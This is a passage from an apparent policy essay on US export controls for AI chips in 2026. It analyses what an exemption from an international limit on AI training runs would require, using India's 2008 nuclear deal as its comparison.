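Even China, the main target of the controls, can get some American chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain sales to China with case-by-case review. The conditions include a limit on shipments of a chip to China and Macau of half the volume that American customers buy for domestic use. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep barred parties from using the chips remotely, and controls on military users still apply. In November the United States approved sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Arab News' *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (2026).

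The same month, BIS moved to keep Chinese companies from getting around the controls by using data centers abroad to rent the best chips, which they could not buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires exporters to have a license if they know that chips are going to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

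The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Data centers that were already selling this much computing to such companies have 90 days to get a license.

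The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, so a government that quietly lets chips pass through to China could lose its own supply.

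Past enforcement gives little reason for confidence. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Chinese company Megaspeed reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China. BIS now expects data centers and exporters to find out who owns their customers, but these businesses also earn money from the sales.

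### India's bargain, part by part

If governments agreed on a limit for AI, an exemption from it would need an equivalent of each part of India's bargain, and the chip permissions provide only some of these equivalents.

| Part of India's bargain | Closest practice in the chip trade | What an AI exemption would need |
|---|---|---|
| Separated facilities | None for the UAE, whose armed forces qualify; limits on military use for China | Listed data centers, and control over copies of the model |
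| Inspections | American officials monitor security and reporting | Independent inspectors who can check chips, training runs and models |
| Access to supply | A fixed number of chips, or license-free sales to named buyers | Chips in installments, or rented computing |
| Testing moratorium | None | Limits on training runs and on the use of dangerous models |
| Consent of a suppliers' group | The United States decides alone | Agreement among the states that control chip production |

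The hardest part of India's exemption to reproduce for AI is the separation of civilian and military facilities. India could put 14 of its 22 reactors on a civilian list because a reactor stays in one place and inspectors can measure the fuel that goes in and out. The chips in a data center, however, can train a hospital model one month and a model for choosing bombing targets the next. Even keeping civilian and military training separate would achieve little if one general-purpose model could do both jobs.

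A government could also keep its military out of the listed data center, train a model there under inspection, and then copy the weights to an army computer. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the army's site could be small. Inspectors would have to establish that no copy of the weights had ever left the data center, which is much harder than tracking plutonium from one plant to another, because plutonium can't be copied.

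Critics of India's deal argued that importing uranium for civilian reactors would free the country's domestic uranium for weapons. The same argument applies to AI chips, because importing them for civilian work would free a country's other chips for its military, even if the military received none of the imports.

American regulators have sometimes instead based restrictions on how chips are used. The November rule does not cover renting chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because BIS considers them less threatening. The same chips could later be used to train something else. The rule requires a license for that change, but BIS could enforce the requirement only if it learned of the change.

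Inspections would be easier to arrange, though no AI counterpart of the IAEA exists to carry them out. In the Gulf, the seller's government does the checking through BIS, which has an export control officer in the UAE and monitors whether G42 and Humain meet their conditions. Those checks seem aimed mainly at preventing diversion or misuse of the chips, and the published terms do not limit the size of the models the companies may train. An exemption from a training limit would need inspectors who could examine the training runs. They would also need to be independent, since a government that profits from chip sales has a reason to overlook problems.

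Chips also differ from reactor fuel as a means of pressure. A reactor uses up its fuel, so a supplier can eventually shut it down by stopping deliveries, which is why India wanted a reserve. Chips keep working for years, so cutting off supply would stop a program from growing but would not disable the chips it already had. A supplier that wanted faster leverage could instead rent out computing in data centers it controlled and end access within minutes. An applicant that wanted its own program would probably resist that, for the same reason India resisted any repeat of Tarapur.

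India's moratorium on nuclear testing is hard to apply to AI. A nuclear test is a distinct event that other countries can often detect from far away, whereas a training run gives off no such signal. Other governments should also want AI models to be tested, because tests help show whether a model is dangerous. The equivalent of India's promise would be to train nothing above a set size and not to use any model that fails its safety tests.

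India needed the consent of every NSG member, but the United States can approve a buyer in the UAE by itself. The July rule gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The process is quick, but other governments have no reason to treat the result as legitimate, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly. A suppliers' group could not limit Chinese sales if China stayed out. If China joined and the group worked by consensus, China could block any exemption it disliked.

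### How much leverage do suppliers have?

For now, suppliers are in a strong position because chip production is so concentrated that a middle power has few alternatives. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the Gulf states as having placed "a huge bet on Nvidia," which exposes them to turmoil at one company as well as to decisions in Washington. American controls also apply abroad. They can cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and the November rule covers American chips even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into its own equipment.

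Chinese chips weaken this leverage. When BIS withdrew the diffusion rule, it also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export controls and lead to fines or prison, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The warning suggests that there was demand for the chips. It may deter companies that do business in the United States, but a foreign government with its own reasons to buy from China could ignore it.

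Downloadable models weaken suppliers' leverage in another way. Chinese developers publish the weights of strong models, and a country can adapt one for its own use without training its own from scratch. No supplier can take the weights back. India had no such alternative in 2005, when its reactors were short of uranium. But a downloaded model does not put a country at the frontier, and serving a whole population takes a lot of chips. Suppliers therefore have much more leverage over a government that insists on matching the leading models than over one that would settle for being some months behind.

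Commercial aims also make Washington less willing to use the leverage. The Commerce Department justified the Gulf approvals partly as a way to promote "continued American AI dominance." A government that wants the world to buy its chips will find it hard to refuse a large customer, especially when China might make the sale instead. Germany faced similar commercial pressure over India's waiver in 2008.

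### A hypothetical exemption

Consider a hypothetical case. The United States, China and most other states have banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft. A middle power that never joined the agreement announces a frontier program. It offers to accept conditions if the members let it train models with up to 10²⁶ operations and sell it the chips. The terms might be:

- **Site.** The country conducts all runs above 10²⁴ at one listed data center with at most 35,000 chips and no connection that would let it pool work with other sites.
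- **Size.** It conducts no more than three such runs a year, none above 10²⁶ operations.
- **Inspection.** Resident inspectors count the chips and check the records of every run for as long as the site operates.
- **Weights.** Finished models stay at the site. Civilian and military users may send them questions through a monitored connection, but nobody may copy the weights.
- **Safety.** Outside testers examine each model, and the country shelves any that could help build biological weapons or carry out advanced AI research on its own.
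- **Supply.** Chips arrive in yearly installments, each of which depends on a clean inspection report.
- **Duration.** The exemption lasts two years. A serious breach suspends it automatically, and the members have to vote to restore it.

At the rate assumed earlier, the site would need about 33 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Three runs would take a little over a quarter of the year and leave the chips free for other work for the rest of it.

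These terms are meant to keep every use, military or civilian, at one site where inspectors can see it, because inspectors could not enforce a separation between the two. The applicant's generals would dislike having foreigners monitor their connection and might well refuse, just as India never let inspectors near its weapons program.

The last term corrects the weakness of India's waiver, which a single friendly government can keep in force. The applicant would probably resist this term as hard as India resisted automatic penalties for a nuclear test.

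The short duration is necessary because the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it falls threefold each year, then in two years the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations would allow models as capable as those that take 9 × 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the permitted ability constant, the members would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds each year.

By the same arithmetic, if the general limit stayed at 10²⁴, any country could lawfully match the applicant's first models in about four years, and perhaps much sooner. The applicant would be accepting permanent inspections in exchange for a temporary lead, so it would want a renewal almost immediately, and the members would have to negotiate again each time.

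### The second applicant and the rival supplier

Suppose a neighbor of the first country then asks for the same terms. The members were able to refuse Pakistan a waiver partly because Khan had sold enrichment technology abroad. Most countries have no comparable record in AI, good or bad, so a refusal would look like favoritism. The neighbor could build a program anyway after being refused. It would also have an incentive to build one before applying, because the first country received its offer only after announcing a program. If the members agreed to the request, there would be two exempt programs, and each government would worry that the other was about to pull ahead.

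A rival supplier would make refusal even harder. If the United States had sponsored the first country, China could offer the neighbor Huawei chips and cite the American exemption to justify it, much as China's critics expected it to do with reactors for Pakistan. China could also make its consent to the first exemption depend on a second one for its own partner. Either way, both countries would probably end up with exemptions. The roles could just as easily be reversed, with China sponsoring the first country and the United States supplying its neighbor.

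The rival supplier might also approach the first applicant and offer chips without resident inspectors. Even if the applicant preferred American chips, it could use the offer to bargain for weaker terms. India had little ability to bargain this way in 2008, because Russia and France belonged to the NSG and were waiting for the group's decision.

A single exemption might therefore last a few years, but it seems unlikely to remain the only one. Each additional exemption would also give members less reason to keep obeying the limit themselves.

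### Criteria open to any state

The members could publish criteria instead of naming a state, and give the same treatment to every state that met them. The neighbor would then have no grounds to complain of favoritism, and both countries would have a reason to accept inspections. A rival supplier could still undercut the criteria, but it could no longer justify doing so by citing a special favor.

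The diffusion rule's security standards were the closest attempt at this, and BIS dropped them before anyone had to comply. The UAE rule keeps a little of the idea, since companies can apply and BIS considers their "compliance capabilities and track record." But BIS also weighs American foreign policy interests, so it can turn down a company that meets every technical standard. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners. That would probably produce a series of individual deals. Even formally neutral criteria can end in deadlock, as they have in the NSG's argument over India and Pakistan since 2016.

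Criteria work well for granting ordinary access to chips. If a data center keeps its chips secure, reports its large customers and stays within the general limit, it hardly matters how many others do the same. Criteria work much less well for granting exemptions from the limit, because the limit is meant to keep the most dangerous projects few. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each exempt program independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Ten programs that all met the criteria would together have an almost 10 percent chance each year. Ten more safeguarded civilian reactors would not add a comparable danger.

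The members could avoid this problem by fixing the total number of runs above the limit instead. They might allow three a year worldwide, all at one shared data center, and let any state that met the criteria take part and use the resulting models. The Hyde Act offers a faint precedent, since a multinational plant is one of the few purposes for which American firms can sell India enrichment technology. A shared site would remove most of the dispute over who deserves an exemption. But it would also deny every participant a national program, and the governments most likely to ask for an exemption are those that want one.
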